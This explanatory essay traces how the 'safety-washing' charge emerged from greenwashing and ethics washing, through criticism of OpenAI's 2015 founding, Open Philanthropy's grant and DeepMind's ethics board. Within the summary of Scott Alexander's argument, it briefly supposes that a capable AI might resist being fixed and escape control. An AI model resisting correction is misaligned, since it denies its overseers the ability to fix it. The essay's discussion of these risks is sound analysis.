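# Where the safety-washing charge came from: ethics washing, safety-branded AI labs and the naming of 2022

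## What a washing charge claims

A washing charge is an accusation that someone claims a virtue for the sake of reputation when their conduct, or the results of their work, do not support the claim. The best known is greenwashing, where the virtue is care for the environment. Two more concern artificial intelligence (AI). Critics use "ethics washing" to mean that technology companies use ethics boards and published principles as cover, and "safety-washing" (also "safetywashing") to mean that AI companies or researchers present their work as making AI safer when it does not. "Ethics washing" was in use by 2018, and "safety-washing" had a written definition by 2022. A common account is that the safety-washing accusation grew out of the ethics-washing one. Testing that account requires knowing what each accusation means, because people apply these words to quite different things and on quite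 different evidence.

### Greenwashing

Greenwashing means misleadingly presenting a company or product as better for the environment than it is. *The Drivers of Greenwashing* (Delmas and Burbano, 2011) defines it as the combination of poor environmental performance and positive communication about that performance. Its firm-level example is General Electric, which advertised its environmental work in a campaign called "Ecomagination" while lobbying against new clean-air requirements from the US Environmental Protection Agency. Its product-level example is ten LG Electronics refrigerator models that carried the government-backed Energy Star label although the energy figures on them were wrong and they did not meet the standard.

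On this definition, neither a polluter that keeps quiet nor a clean company that boasts is greenwashing. Delmas and Burbano also describe two routes into greenwashing. A polluting firm can start making green claims, or a firm that already makes them can let its environmental performance slip. The second route doesn't require anyone to have lied at the start, so an organisation that begins with a sincere promise can still take it.

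"Greenwashing" is modelled on "whitewash". NRDC's *What Is Greenwashing?*, an explainer from an American environmental group, gives the usual origin story: Jay Westerveld, then a student, coined the word in a 1986 essay after a hotel in Fiji asked him to reuse his towels for the planet's sake, which also saved the hotel money. Grammarphobia's *Greenwashing and pinkwashing* (2022), a language blog's history of such words, casts doubt on this story. Its search of book, newspaper and scholarly databases did not turn up the essay, but it did find the earliest known use, an August 1983 editorial in The Louisville Times that mocked a plan for open land between two Colorado towns as "political greenwash". The Oxford English Dictionary's first citation is from 1987 for "greenwash" and from 1990 for "greenwashing", the same year as in Merriam-Webster's *greenwashing* entry. More than one person may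 well have coined the word.

### Ethics washing and safety-washing

The Carnegie Council, a New York institute for ethics in international affairs, defines ethics washing as feigning ethical consideration to improve how others see a person or organisation. This definition is broad enough to include universities and diversity programmes. In arguments about AI, critics usually make the narrower, more political charge that a company uses ethics boards, principles or debate as cover, mainly to delay or replace binding regulation. Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach, senior fellows at the Council, say the result is an illusory sense that someone is dealing with the ethical issues, which then serves to justify pressing ahead.

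Safety-washing has two slightly different definitions. One comes from *Beware safety-washing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which is a discussion site for people who want to do the most good with their money and careers. The post is mainly about companies, and defines safety-washing as misleading people into thinking that a product or practice is safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company, when this is not so. For example, a company might start a safety team and feature it in the media but not give it much power. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is about research. It applies the word to techniques that do no more for the safety of AI systems than for their other properties, but still pass for "safety research". The paper compares this with ordinary computing, where people can tell a faster machine from a more secure one. If speed and security were as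 closely linked as ability and safety are in AI, someone could present speed gains as security work.

Understanding the research version of the charge requires a few terms. *Alignment* is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. *Capabilities research* is work that makes AI systems able to do more, whether or not it makes them safer; the clearest example is training a larger model. Ren and colleagues point out that the two overlap, because people prefer intelligent assistants, so a system that better suits human preferences may also be more capable. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some researchers, funders and forum writers, here called the existential-risk community, treat advanced AI as such a risk. This gives them a particular reason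 to object to safety-washing. If capable AI is the danger, capabilities research under a safety label is worse than wasted effort, because it may bring the danger closer.

Some people who work on AI safety don't share the worry about existential risk, which complicates the charge. *Beware safety-washing* lists, among the tactics of a washing company, using "safety" to mean making AI unbiased and not hateful. A commenter on the post objected with the example of a researcher who finds the arguments for existential risk flimsy and works instead on harms from nearer-term systems, such as faulty medical diagnosis. The commenter wrote that this researcher is literally making AI safer but could still be accused of safety-washing. The commenter liked the post's suggestion of saying "existential safety" for the narrower meaning. When people don't say which meaning they intend, a charge of safety-washing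 can turn out to be a disagreement about the word "safety".

### The parts of the charge

A washing charge has four parts, and a complaint that lacks any of them is a different kind of complaint. The first is a public claim, such as an advertisement, a company charter or the title of a research paper. The second is an audience whose opinion matters to the claimant. Delmas and Burbano count regulators, campaign groups, consumers and investors among the outside pressures on a firm. For AI, the list should also include recruits and funders, since *Beware safety-washing* raises the concern that people work for harmful projects, or fund them, because they do not know of the harm. The third part is a gap between the claim and what the claimant does or achieves. The fourth is a benefit to the claimant, such as sales, a grant, easier hiring or a law that never passes. In the General Electric case,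 the campaign made the claim, and the gap was between the campaign and the company's lobbying. The benefit, if the charge is right, was a green reputation without having to comply with the rules the company was fighting.

Most disputes are about the gap. The same commenter on *Beware safety-washing* argued that anyone can look up a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so it is very hard to say objectively that a company is "doing it wrong". The commenter feared that the word would become a "bludgeon" against people who favour a different approach. The post's author accepted the point but doubted that the right approach to the climate or to humane farming is as well understood as the commenter implied. *The Means and End of Greenwash* (Lyon and Montgomery, 2015), a review of the academic literature, offers support for that doubt. It criticises Delmas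 and Burbano's definition because it works only if someone can add up a firm's whole environmental record and call it good or bad.

The commenter's objection is serious, but it has much more force against some charges than others. A critic needs something close to a theory of AI safety to show that a piece of safety research does not help, but not to show that a company ignored its own safety board.

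### Charges against conduct and charges against research

Larkfield, an invented company, announces that a board of five outside experts will review every new AI model before release. Job candidates mention the board in interviews, and a government minister praises it. The board later writes to ask for a three-month delay because it thinks a new model is too good at breaking into computer networks. Larkfield releases the model the following week and never answers the letter. To call this safety-washing, a critic needs the announcement, the letter and the release date. It hardly matters whether the board was right about the model, because Larkfield said it would take outside review seriously and did not.

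In an invented research paper, a university team trains a chatbot on more text and human feedback and presents the result as a step towards safer assistants. On a test of medical questions, the share of dangerous answers falls from 20 in 100 to 12. Then another group trains a model of about the same general ability, without trying to make it safer, and it also gives 12 dangerous answers in 100. The improvement seems to have come with the added ability. The paper's result therefore lacks *differential progress*, meaning progress on safety beyond what would have come anyway from systems becoming more capable. The team did everything it says it did, so the critic can't point to a broken promise and depends entirely on the comparison with the other model. That comparison shows only that the gain on this one test was no larger than added ability would bring. The method might still help in some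 way that the test does not measure.

Organisation theorists have established terms for both situations, which Lyon and Montgomery explain. "Decoupling" is a disconnect between an organisation's structure and its activities, as when a firm creates a sustainability department but gives it too few staff and little influence. Larkfield's board is an example of this. In "means/ends decoupling", the organisation does act, but the action may not serve the goal. Their example is firms that adopt biofuels to reduce global warming when it is unclear that biofuels help. The chatbot paper fits this second category. Lyon and Montgomery add, from the literature on sustainability, that outsiders who insist on particular practices can make means/ends decoupling worse, because firms then comply with the practice whether or not it works.

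A washing charge can also target both a company and its research. If Larkfield cites the chatbot paper in its recruiting as proof of its commitment to safety, a critic who uses the paper to attack the company has to show both that the research adds little and that the company is using it to its advantage.

### Deceit, self-deception and incentive

How much blame a washing charge carries depends on what the accused organization knew. The most serious charge is deliberate deceit. To prove it against Larkfield, a critic would need evidence of knowledge, such as a message in which the chief executive says that the board is only there for the newspapers, or testimony from someone who was in the room. A gap between Larkfield's words and actions would not be enough, because companies break promises for many reasons. American advertising law makes a similar distinction. Delmas and Burbano explain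 that the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive environmental marketing, but criminal liability depends on an intent to defraud or mislead.

A milder version is self-deception. Larkfield's managers may sincerely have thought that the board was fussing. Delmas and Burbano list "optimistic bias" and narrow framing of decisions among the psychological causes of greenwashing. Evidence for this version would be private statements that match the public ones, plus signs that the managers set aside contrary information they had or judged their own model more gently than a rival's. Without those signs, the critic has found only an honest mistake. The 1983 editorial about the Colorado towns made roughly this charge when it called the open land a salve for guilty consciences.

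The weakest version of the charge doesn't require any intent to mislead. In an article from Columbia Business School, Burbano describes managers whose firms reward them for the number of their environmental communications, and who may then tick boxes without thinking about what is going on. The same could happen in research if funders started to favour papers with "safety" in the title. More papers, including the chatbot paper, would use the word, and readers could come away with an overly positive picture of the field even if each team described its own experiment accurately. The evidence for this version is the reward itself and a pattern that follows it across many papers or companies, such as a surge in safety labels soon after the money arrives. A single paper or company isn't enough to establish that pattern.

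Scholars disagree about whether the milder versions deserve the name. Bowen, who wrote the first book-length academic study of greenwashing, reserves the word for environmental changes that are merely symbolic and deliberately so. Lyon and Montgomery reject that restriction, arguing that people can infer too much even from a careful statement. Ren and colleagues leave the matter open, perhaps unintentionally. Their abstract describes safetywashing as capability gains that "are misrepresented as safety advancements", which suggests that someone is misrepresenting them, but their fuller definition says the techniques are "misconstrued", which requires only a mistaken reader. The broad usage seems more practical because intent is so hard to prove, but critics who have shown only a bad incentive will often sound as if they had caught someone in a lie.

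### Three questions about origins

An accusation can be older than its name. Jerry Mander, a former advertising executive, was attacking companies' green advertising as "ecopornography" in the early years of the environmental movement, before the first known use of "greenwash". To find out when an accusation was first made, one has to look for its parts, whatever the accuser called it.

The accusation's name can be dated only to the earliest example anyone has found, and a better search can push that date back, as happened when it moved from 1986 to 1983.

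A shared word is poor evidence that one group of critics took the charge from another, because anyone who knows "greenwashing" can make a similar compound. The earliest use of "pinkwashing" as a charge of this kind that Grammarphobia found dates from 2002 and concerns companies that co-opted breast cancer awareness; by 2011 an opinion writer was using the same word about Israel's publicity over its treatment of gay people. Better evidence of borrowing would be a citation, an acknowledgement, or a person who belonged to both groups. The people who named safety-washing may have taken the idea from critics of AI ethics boards, as is commonly said, or directly from environmentalists.

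## Objections to OpenAI's founding, 2015–2017

People worried about existential risk may also have been making the accusation before they had a word for it. Their target would have been OpenAI, a non-profit AI lab that a group of entrepreneurs and researchers announced on 11 December 2015. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) named Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Peter Thiel among its backers, and Ilya Sutskever, a deep-learning researcher from Google, among its engineers. Musk had already called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, but several writers who agreed with him thought the lab he was backing would make things worse.

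### What the founders promised

OpenAI announced that it aimed to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, without any need to make money. It also said that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", in wording that *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the same day. The word "safely" limits the promise to sharing what is safe to share, which is much more cautious than promising to share everything. The copy on OpenAI's own site (OpenAI, 2015) now reads "as possible", without "safely", and at least one critic was quoting it that way within a week of the announcement.

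The founders' reasoning began with the belief that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. Altman wrote this to Musk in May 2015, adding that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the founders' correspondence published years later. In public, Musk and Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that they preferred many AIs to a few. Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually, and said that everyone would be able to use it. When Levy asked whether this would empower a "Dr. Evil", Altman answered that most people are good and that their many AIs would hold the occasional bad actor in check. He was more afraid of a single, very powerful AI with nothing to counteract it.

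Safety was part of the case for OpenAI from the start, but the founders mostly meant safety from a monopoly on AI. Their critics were more worried that nobody would be able to control the AI.

### Alexander's case against openness

On 17 December 2015 Scott Alexander replied to the Levy interview with *Should AI Be Open?*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. It opens with a parable set in 1920. Some well-meaning people fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb, so they invent a bomb that anyone can make from the parts of a Model T car and send the instructions to every household. The bomb destroys a hemisphere if it is built slightly wrong, and within a week both hemispheres are gone.

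Alexander thinks the question about Dr. Evil wrongly takes for granted that somebody will be able to *use* a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. He proposes two other characters, Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could escape control and destroy humanity, and will test a design for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first, and would win a fair race because skipping the tests saves years. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give that side an advantage. But if Dr. Good publishes each discovery, Dr. Amoral can download the plans and switch the machine on while Dr. Good is still testing, so openness lets the most careless person in the world set the pace.

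Alexander grants that openness would help if AI improves slowly from below human level to above it and people can control it. There would then probably be many AIs of roughly equal ability, which their makers could adjust until they cooperate. The remaining worry would be who owns the AIs, and distributing them widely is a sensible answer to that.

Alexander argues that the benefit disappears in a "hard takeoff", where AI goes from modest to vastly superhuman ability in a very short time. Nobody would then have the AIs for long enough to balance one another. His evidence that this could happen is mostly analogy. Evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more passed before hominids had nuclear weapons. Human brains seem to differ from chimpanzee brains more in size than in mechanism, and size is easy to add to a computer.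 These comparisons make a sudden jump easier to imagine, but tens of thousands of years is a long time, and they can't show that AI would make the jump in a month. Alexander says he lacks the space to do the arguments justice, and refers readers to the book *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

His other premise is that AI is hard to control. Programs do what their programmers wrote, which is often not what the programmers meant. Even after years of work and daily use by millions of people, Google Maps still occasionally directs a driver off a cliff. Google then quietly fixes it, but a sufficiently capable AI might resist being fixed. If the path from an AI as clever as a cow to a superhuman one is short, researchers will learn little about the superhuman system by testing the cow-level one. A careful team therefore needs plenty of time at the cow-level stage, and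 publication takes that time away.

Alexander then considers which dangers could justify such a risk. He points out that Microsoft once seemed about to monopolise computing, but Apple and Google overtook it. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so the poor are unlikely to go without. Governments break up companies that grow too powerful. He argues that an AI could outgrow a government before the government reacted only if takeoff were fast, and the founders' plan works least well in that case.

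Alexander accuses the founders of a dangerous mistake but does not suspect them of using safety as a cover, so his objection is not a washing charge. He notes that many of them had read Bostrom and were deeply concerned. He hopes that they know something he doesn't, and his best guess is that competition between careless teams had become so intense that OpenAI was "an act of desperation", a gamble to get at least some safety research done.

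### Bostrom on openness and the close race

Bostrom reached a similar worry more cautiously in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He separates the *control problem*, roughly his name for alignment, from the *political problem*, how to get the people who have the AI to use it for the common good. The founders' fear of monopoly belongs to the political problem. Bostrom accepts that openness helps with that problem, because it makes a small group less likely to capture the benefits. He also thinks openness is probably good in the near term, since it lets more people use existing techniques.

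His main concern is the last stage of the race. If all developers have the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and the leader's margin shrinks. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test after the rest of the AI is finished. A leader who is a year ahead has time for that, but one who is only a month ahead would be overtaken by someone less careful. The same goes for a mechanism that makes the AI run a hundred times slower. With enough teams close behind, at least one will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards.

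Bostrom also disputes Altman's idea that many AIs would police one another. He points out that the presence of many competing humans did little to protect the other hominid species that once shared the planet. AIs built from the same published code might all have the same flaw, and openness makes shared code more likely.

But Bostrom does not condemn every kind of openness. Sharing safety techniques seems unambiguously good to him, provided it does not reveal too much else. Outsiders may be better than insiders at spotting dangers, because people fool themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities. Even sharing code may do little harm while advanced AI is far off, since the information would have spread anyway. A lab could therefore start open and close later, but a promise of openness that the lab can withdraw does not reassure anyone who fears a monopoly.

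OpenAI's leaders had privately settled on something close to this plan. Someone sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay, and on 2 January 2016 Sutskever wrote to the other founders about it. In the passage that Willison (2024) quotes, Sutskever agreed with Alexander that if takeoff is fast and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything helps the unscrupulous. He concluded that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. He took "open" to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, which did not require the lab to share the science. He wrote that sharing everything was still right "for recruitment purposes" in the meantime.

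OpenAI published the email in 2024, during its dispute with Musk, as VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* reported. The critics of 2015 to 2017 had no access to it. The email answers Alexander quite well. It also shows OpenAI using openness to attract staff while planning to be less open later, which has some elements of a washing charge, though one about openness rather than safety.

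### Hoffman's two branches

The argument closest to the later charge came from another blogger, Ben Hoffman, in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017). He describes the founding as a case of good people whose money made a problem worse. In his account, some people warned that humanity might learn to build a superintelligence before it learned to align one. Others, who had money but no technical expertise, listened and paid for a solution. The result was a lab whose main strategy was to hire top researchers, do cutting-edge capabilities research and publish the results.

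Hoffman does not claim to know whether that research leads towards superintelligence, so he takes each case in turn.

Suppose that it does. Before OpenAI, Hoffman argues, Google's London lab DeepMind was well ahead of everyone else. A lab with a comfortable lead can stop and check its work if it thinks it is about to do something dangerous. Now that OpenAI is a credible competitor, DeepMind has a reason to hurry. Each lab may also trust itself more than the other. If one sees its rival rushing and fears the result, it may release its own AI before it is sure that the AI is safe. Because OpenAI publishes, it also helps to create further competitors, some of whom may care less about safety than either lab. Here Hoffman mostly builds on Alexander and Bostrom, and recommends both to his readers.

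Hoffman thinks it more likely that the research has little to do with superintelligence. In that case, there is no dangerous race, and sharing the results is a public good. But he argues that by presenting short-run capabilities work as a way to safe superintelligence, OpenAI draws resources away from organisations that work on the actual problem. He names the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian non-profit that did mathematical work on alignment, and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford. Donors may think they have already paid for safety. Newcomers who want to work on alignment will have a harder time finding such work, because a lab that mainly builds capabilities will dominate the public image of AI safety.

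This second branch has the substance of the safety-washing charge, five years before the charge was defined in writing. It holds that OpenAI is publicly presented as a route to safe AI, that its research does not match this claim, and that the claim brings it a larger share of money, attention and talent. The audience is donors and potential researchers, the same people *Beware safety-washing* later expressed concern about. Hoffman never uses the word "safety-washing", and he recommends Alexander and Bostrom rather than critics of corporate ethics.

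Hoffman also does not accuse OpenAI of deceit. He writes that its founders were trying to do good and that many of its staff seemed genuinely concerned about safety. His example is Paul Christiano, a former housemate and an OpenAI researcher, whom he calls one of the most careful thinkers on the subject. Christiano had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of practical research questions. But Hoffman could not see why safety work and capabilities work belonged in the same organisation. He says he had talked to many people in the field and found nobody who would defend OpenAI's original plan as their own opinion.

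Hoffman was less generous in the comments. When a reader pointed out that senior staff had promised not to release anything dangerous, whatever Musk said about democratising AI, Hoffman called this "strategic ambiguity" and suggested treating OpenAI as a bid for the "Good Guys AI" brand. He complained that the lab watered down the idea of safety by implying that widespread access was a safety measure, and he called such labs "safety-branded". He warned that if people confused safety with sharing weak AI, they would "work on the easier problem and call it the harder one". Critics later said nearly the same thing about individual research papers.

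### Open Philanthropy's reasons

Hoffman was writing just after OpenAI received a grant from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk with close ties to the effective altruism movement. In *OpenAI General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy said it had recommended $30 million, at $10 million a year for three years. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other board member, oversee the lab's safety and governance work.

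Open Philanthropy's explanation works as a reply to the objections, and it listed Alexander's essay among its sources. Open Philanthropy said it had disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis on wide distribution at the launch. It thought distribution might reduce risk, but that labs might instead need to keep some breakthroughs secure. OpenAI had since published material closer to the view that some secrecy might be needed, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

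Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It wanted to be closely involved with a lab that was explicitly trying to build *transformative AI*, which its staff described as AI with an impact at least comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. It thought such labs would be essential for creating a place to do technical safety research and for making concern about AI risk respectable. If transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that worked only on risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research, "to the extent that there is promising work to be done".

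Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, explained the reasoning behind the grant in a talk that year, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017). He said the grant was not a strong vote for openness, since OpenAI had made clear that it would hold back a result if it expected terrible consequences. He also doubted that capabilities and safety were two separate technologies in a race. In his experience, researchers needed a certain amount of capability before they could do much of the safety research. If he was right, that answers Hoffman's puzzle about one organisation doing both.

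Both sides largely agreed on the facts. Open Philanthropy wrote that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing the state of the art. Christiano, speaking for himself in the comments on Hoffman's post, agreed that OpenAI was not investing much in alignment at that point. The two sides disagreed about whether a seat inside such a lab was worth more than support for people outside it.

Open Philanthropy had thin evidence on that question, and its advisers were not independent. It chose OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading candidates largely on the views of its technical advisers. Two of them, Christiano and Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this on the same page. Sarah Constantin, commenting under Hoffman's post, said that from the outside it looked like nepotism. She also objected that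 a donor who gives to gain influence has little to show the public, because the influence happens in private, whereas a donor who gives to the best organisation can publish its comparison.

Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that Open Philanthropy had given more than money for its seat, which some people thought cheap at about 3% of OpenAI's eventual endowment. If $30 million hardly mattered to the lab, Hoffman reasoned, it must have been getting something else, and the obvious candidate was Open Philanthropy's endorsement of it as a safety venture. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $500,000, one-sixtieth as much. In the LessWrong discussion of the follow-up, Hoffman asked why, if money was plentiful and the risk so important, Open Philanthropy did not give MIRI as much as it could use.

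This is the closest Hoffman came to describing safety as reputational cover, and his readers asked for evidence. One, who wrote as Aceso Under Glass and disclosed a friendship with someone close to the deal, pointed out that OpenAI already had famous founders, full funding and all the talent it wanted. Another could not think of anyone who had taken the grant as proof that OpenAI was serious about safety. Hoffman replied with a prediction, plausible but untested at the time, that people a year later would see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's safety grants and assume that the experts agreed.

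### The replies to Hoffman

Some readers thought Hoffman was wrong to describe a contest between OpenAI and DeepMind, because Facebook, Google Brain, Microsoft and Baidu all had large AI research groups before OpenAI existed. Andrew Schreiber agreed that an arms race was coming but blamed AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. He thought its 4–1 victory over the Korean champion Lee Sedol had done far more than OpenAI to rouse governments in Asia. Hoffman conceded that he might have overrated DeepMind. That weakens his first branch considerably, because one more lab matters less in a field of seven than in a field of two. By June, Aceso Under Glass could also point to research on learning from human feedback that OpenAI and DeepMind had published together, which at least shows that their safety teams were on good terms.

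Christiano gave the most thorough reply. He accepted that more groups are harder to coordinate, other things being equal, but thought it nearly as plausible that another well-intentioned group would help. He argued that someone in Musk's position, convinced that Google was likely to do something destructive, would be unlikely to stay out just to keep the number of groups down. He therefore suggested that the real disagreement was about whether OpenAI would be more committed than its rivals to making AI go well. On openness, he thought that access to the results of 2017 would matter little to future competitors compared with hardware and researchers. But he thought an unconditional promise to publish everything could become a problem, and he would have preferred OpenAI to communicate differently.

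He replied to the second branch that ordinary machine learning might lead to powerful AI, so researchers should work on aligning it now. Constantin answered that this was the easy part of the problem. She wrote that there was nothing wrong with starting there, but OpenAI was the most visible institution in the field, and the grant would lead technically minded people to think the easy part was the whole problem. Without accusing anyone of lying, she argued that they had an incentive to believe this, because it meant they could work on the most important problem in the world without leaving a normal career in machine learning.

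Christiano disputed the word "easy". MIRI's researchers, as he understood them, thought his approach was close to impossible, while he gave it about even odds of working. He wanted people to try the simpler approaches thoroughly before rallying behind a much stranger one. Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger, said both descriptions could be true, because Christiano's path was far easier if it worked but probably didn't work.

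Years later, people still disagreed about the grant's effect. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter who had reviewed correspondence from 2016 and spoken to Karnofsky saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the money. The commenter thought it would more likely have raised funds and created its for-profit arm sooner than 2019. On the board, Karnofsky had pressed the leadership to spend time on safety and governance, but the commenter was unsure how much of this could legally be made public. Another participant compared research to drawing balls from an urn at a million dollars each, with every extra draw raising the chance of a breakthrough. Neither could say how far the board seat, the benefit Open Philanthropy had paid for, had changed OpenAI's decisions.

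### How much depends on a fast takeoff

Alexander weighs two extreme cases, a fast takeoff with hard control and a slow takeoff with easy control. If takeoff is fast but AI stays obedient, he still opposes openness, since Dr. Evil could overpower a government before it noticed. If takeoff is slow but control is hard, his case against openness is much weaker, because a single download could finish off humanity only in a fast takeoff. A careless team's AI would probably misbehave while others could still stop it, and everyone would learn from the failure. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Hoffman's first post argued that openness might even help here, because any country with a computer science department could build something to protect itself if another country failed to control its AI.

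Bostrom's argument about pausing requires only a close race and a safety measure that takes time or reduces performance, and both could occur while AI improves gradually. A slow takeoff would still lower the stakes, because a careless winner's lead would give it less power over everyone else.

Hoffman says the main danger of an arms race lies in a fast takeoff. If progress stays smooth past human level, he writes, there may be plenty of time to correct mistakes. The second branch of his argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff, because OpenAI could divert money and people from alignment whether superintelligence arrives in a week or over thirty years. This branch does assume that aligning a superintelligence is a different kind of problem from making current systems behave, and Hoffman put the probability of that above one half. A fast takeoff would make it more likely, since weaker systems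 would then give researchers less to learn from, but it could be true without one.

If it is false, the accusation is much weaker. Hoffman accepted that Christiano's kind of safety work might then be enough, but said that "AI safety" would not need its own name, because it would just be part of capabilities research. Christiano asked why that should follow. It doesn't seem to, because even if the same methods can make a system both capable and safe, a lab can still use them to improve capabilities and neglect safety.

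## Company ethics boards and the first uses of "ethics washing", 2014–2018

DeepMind, the lab that Hoffman thought OpenAI had pushed into a race, already had a safety arrangement. Google reportedly agreed to set up an ethics board as a condition of buying the lab in January 2014. If the board's job was to guard against dangerous AI but it existed mainly for show, it would be an early case of both ethics washing and safety-washing. There is good evidence that this was the board's job, but very little evidence either way on whether it was for show.

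### What Google promised

The technology news site The Information reported on 26 January 2014 that Google had agreed to create the ethics board to prevent abuse of DeepMind's technology, citing two people familiar with the deal. The Verge relayed the report in *Google's DeepMind acquisition might be about search, not robots*, writing that DeepMind had made the board a condition of the sale and that the two companies would run it jointly and write rules for what Google could do with the technology. Neither company confirmed this at the time.

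Other reporters had little to go on. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* asked what the condition meant and answered "No idea". Some turned to a 2011 interview in which Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, called AI the "number 1 risk for this century" and said human extinction would probably occur. NZEDGE's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* reported that warning alongside the sale and called the new body a "safety and ethics review board". According to Center for Journalism Ethics' *Do data robots need their own set of ethics?*, Bianca Bosker of The Huffington Post also suggested Legg's outlook as a possible motive. The guess was reasonable, but it rested on a three-year-old interview, not on the terms of the deal. In *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, two professional ethicists, Lin and Selinger (2014), asked whether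 the board was a basic precaution or a last attempt to save humanity, and said they did not want to feed the rumours.

People worried about existential risk noticed the board early and did not treat it as a cover story. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI, mentioned the "rumored" board in his February 2014 newsletter and told readers that Legg took AI risk quite seriously and was far from the only person at DeepMind who did.

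DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, gave better evidence of the board's purpose. MIT Technology Review reported in a December 2014 profile, which 9to5Google quoted, that he was setting up the board to consider the possible downsides of advanced AI. Hassabis joked that DeepMind was still playing Atari games, but said it was on "the first rungs of the ladder".

Later accounts agree with his. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, said in The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* (January 2017) that as far as he knew Google's offer had not been the best financially, and that DeepMind took it partly because Google promised a neutral ethics and safety board. He had not been privy to the negotiations. In October 2017 another founder, Mustafa Suleyman, said that the board dealt with *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a hypothetical AI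 that could do intellectual tasks as well as people or better. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* repeated his remark and put AGI ten to thirty years away.

The journalist Hal Hodson gave the latest and most specific account. His *DeepMind and Google* (2019) described a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which the two companies had signed in the year before the sale. It put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it was built, under the ethics board's control. Hodson's anonymous source said the agreement was far from cosmetic, because it gave DeepMind solid legal backing against its parent company. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about it. Still, an investor, two founders and a person close to the transaction all connect the board with advanced AI, and nobody seems to have contradicted them.

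### What outsiders could learn about the board

The Guardian asked DeepMind and Google about the board several times in three years and got one answer on the record. In January 2016 Hassabis said that the board had convened, that it was internal and discussed confidential matters, and that its purpose for the moment was to educate its members. A few months later he told MIT Technology Review, in *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (2016), that he would probably disclose the members' names "shortly". He said they included lawyers and businesspeople, and that he hoped to convene a second, external board shared by several companies. He also said DeepMind was nowhere near anything it would worry about. In January 2017 DeepMind still would not say who sat on the board, what it discussed or whether it had officially met.

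The board seems to have met at least once. A *Book review* on LessWrong quotes Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, on a gathering at Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which the reviewer identifies as a meeting of DeepMind's safety board. Musk and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman attended as guests and heard DeepMind's plans. In Mallaby's account, they then used this information to "double-cross" Hassabis by helping to start OpenAI. Ethics boards are often advised to include outside members, but this episode may help explain why DeepMind became so guarded about its own board.

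The first part of a washing charge is a public claim, and in 2014 Google had hardly made one about its ethics board. It promised the board to a handful of DeepMind founders during negotiations, and the public learned of it from a leak. The promise did help Google acquire DeepMind, but a company that wanted a reputation for responsibility would probably have put out a press release. By 2017, however, senior people at DeepMind were publicly citing the board as one of the ways the company led on ethics.

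Outsiders still could not show that the board's work fell short of the claim, because they didn't know what the board did. A board waiting for AGI would also have had little to do in 2016, even if all its members were sincere. Bostrom told The Guardian that since the board was concerned with long-term issues, doing it well probably mattered more than doing it quickly. The newspaper complained about secrecy, which is a fair but smaller complaint. No critic of the period seems to have accused DeepMind of using the board as cover for building dangerous AI, although the elements of a safety-washing charge were present.

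### Patient records and Google's principles

Critics had a stronger case against DeepMind's work in medicine. DeepMind was building an app called Streams to warn doctors when a patient's condition got worse, and the Royal Free, a London hospital trust in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), gave it the records of 1.6 million people for the project. Quartz recalled that a 2016 New Scientist investigation had revealed DeepMind's access to "legally inappropriate" patient data. Hodson reports that the British information commissioner later found that the hospital had broken the law in its handling of the data. The finding did not apply to DeepMind.

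DeepMind had a separate panel for this work, called the Independent Reviewers, which included the editor of the medical journal The Lancet. Suleyman said DeepMind would not pay them and that they would be free to speak publicly. DeepMind signed its first data agreement with the Royal Free in September 2015 and did not set up the panel until February 2016, so the reviewers could not have stopped the transfer that caused the scandal.

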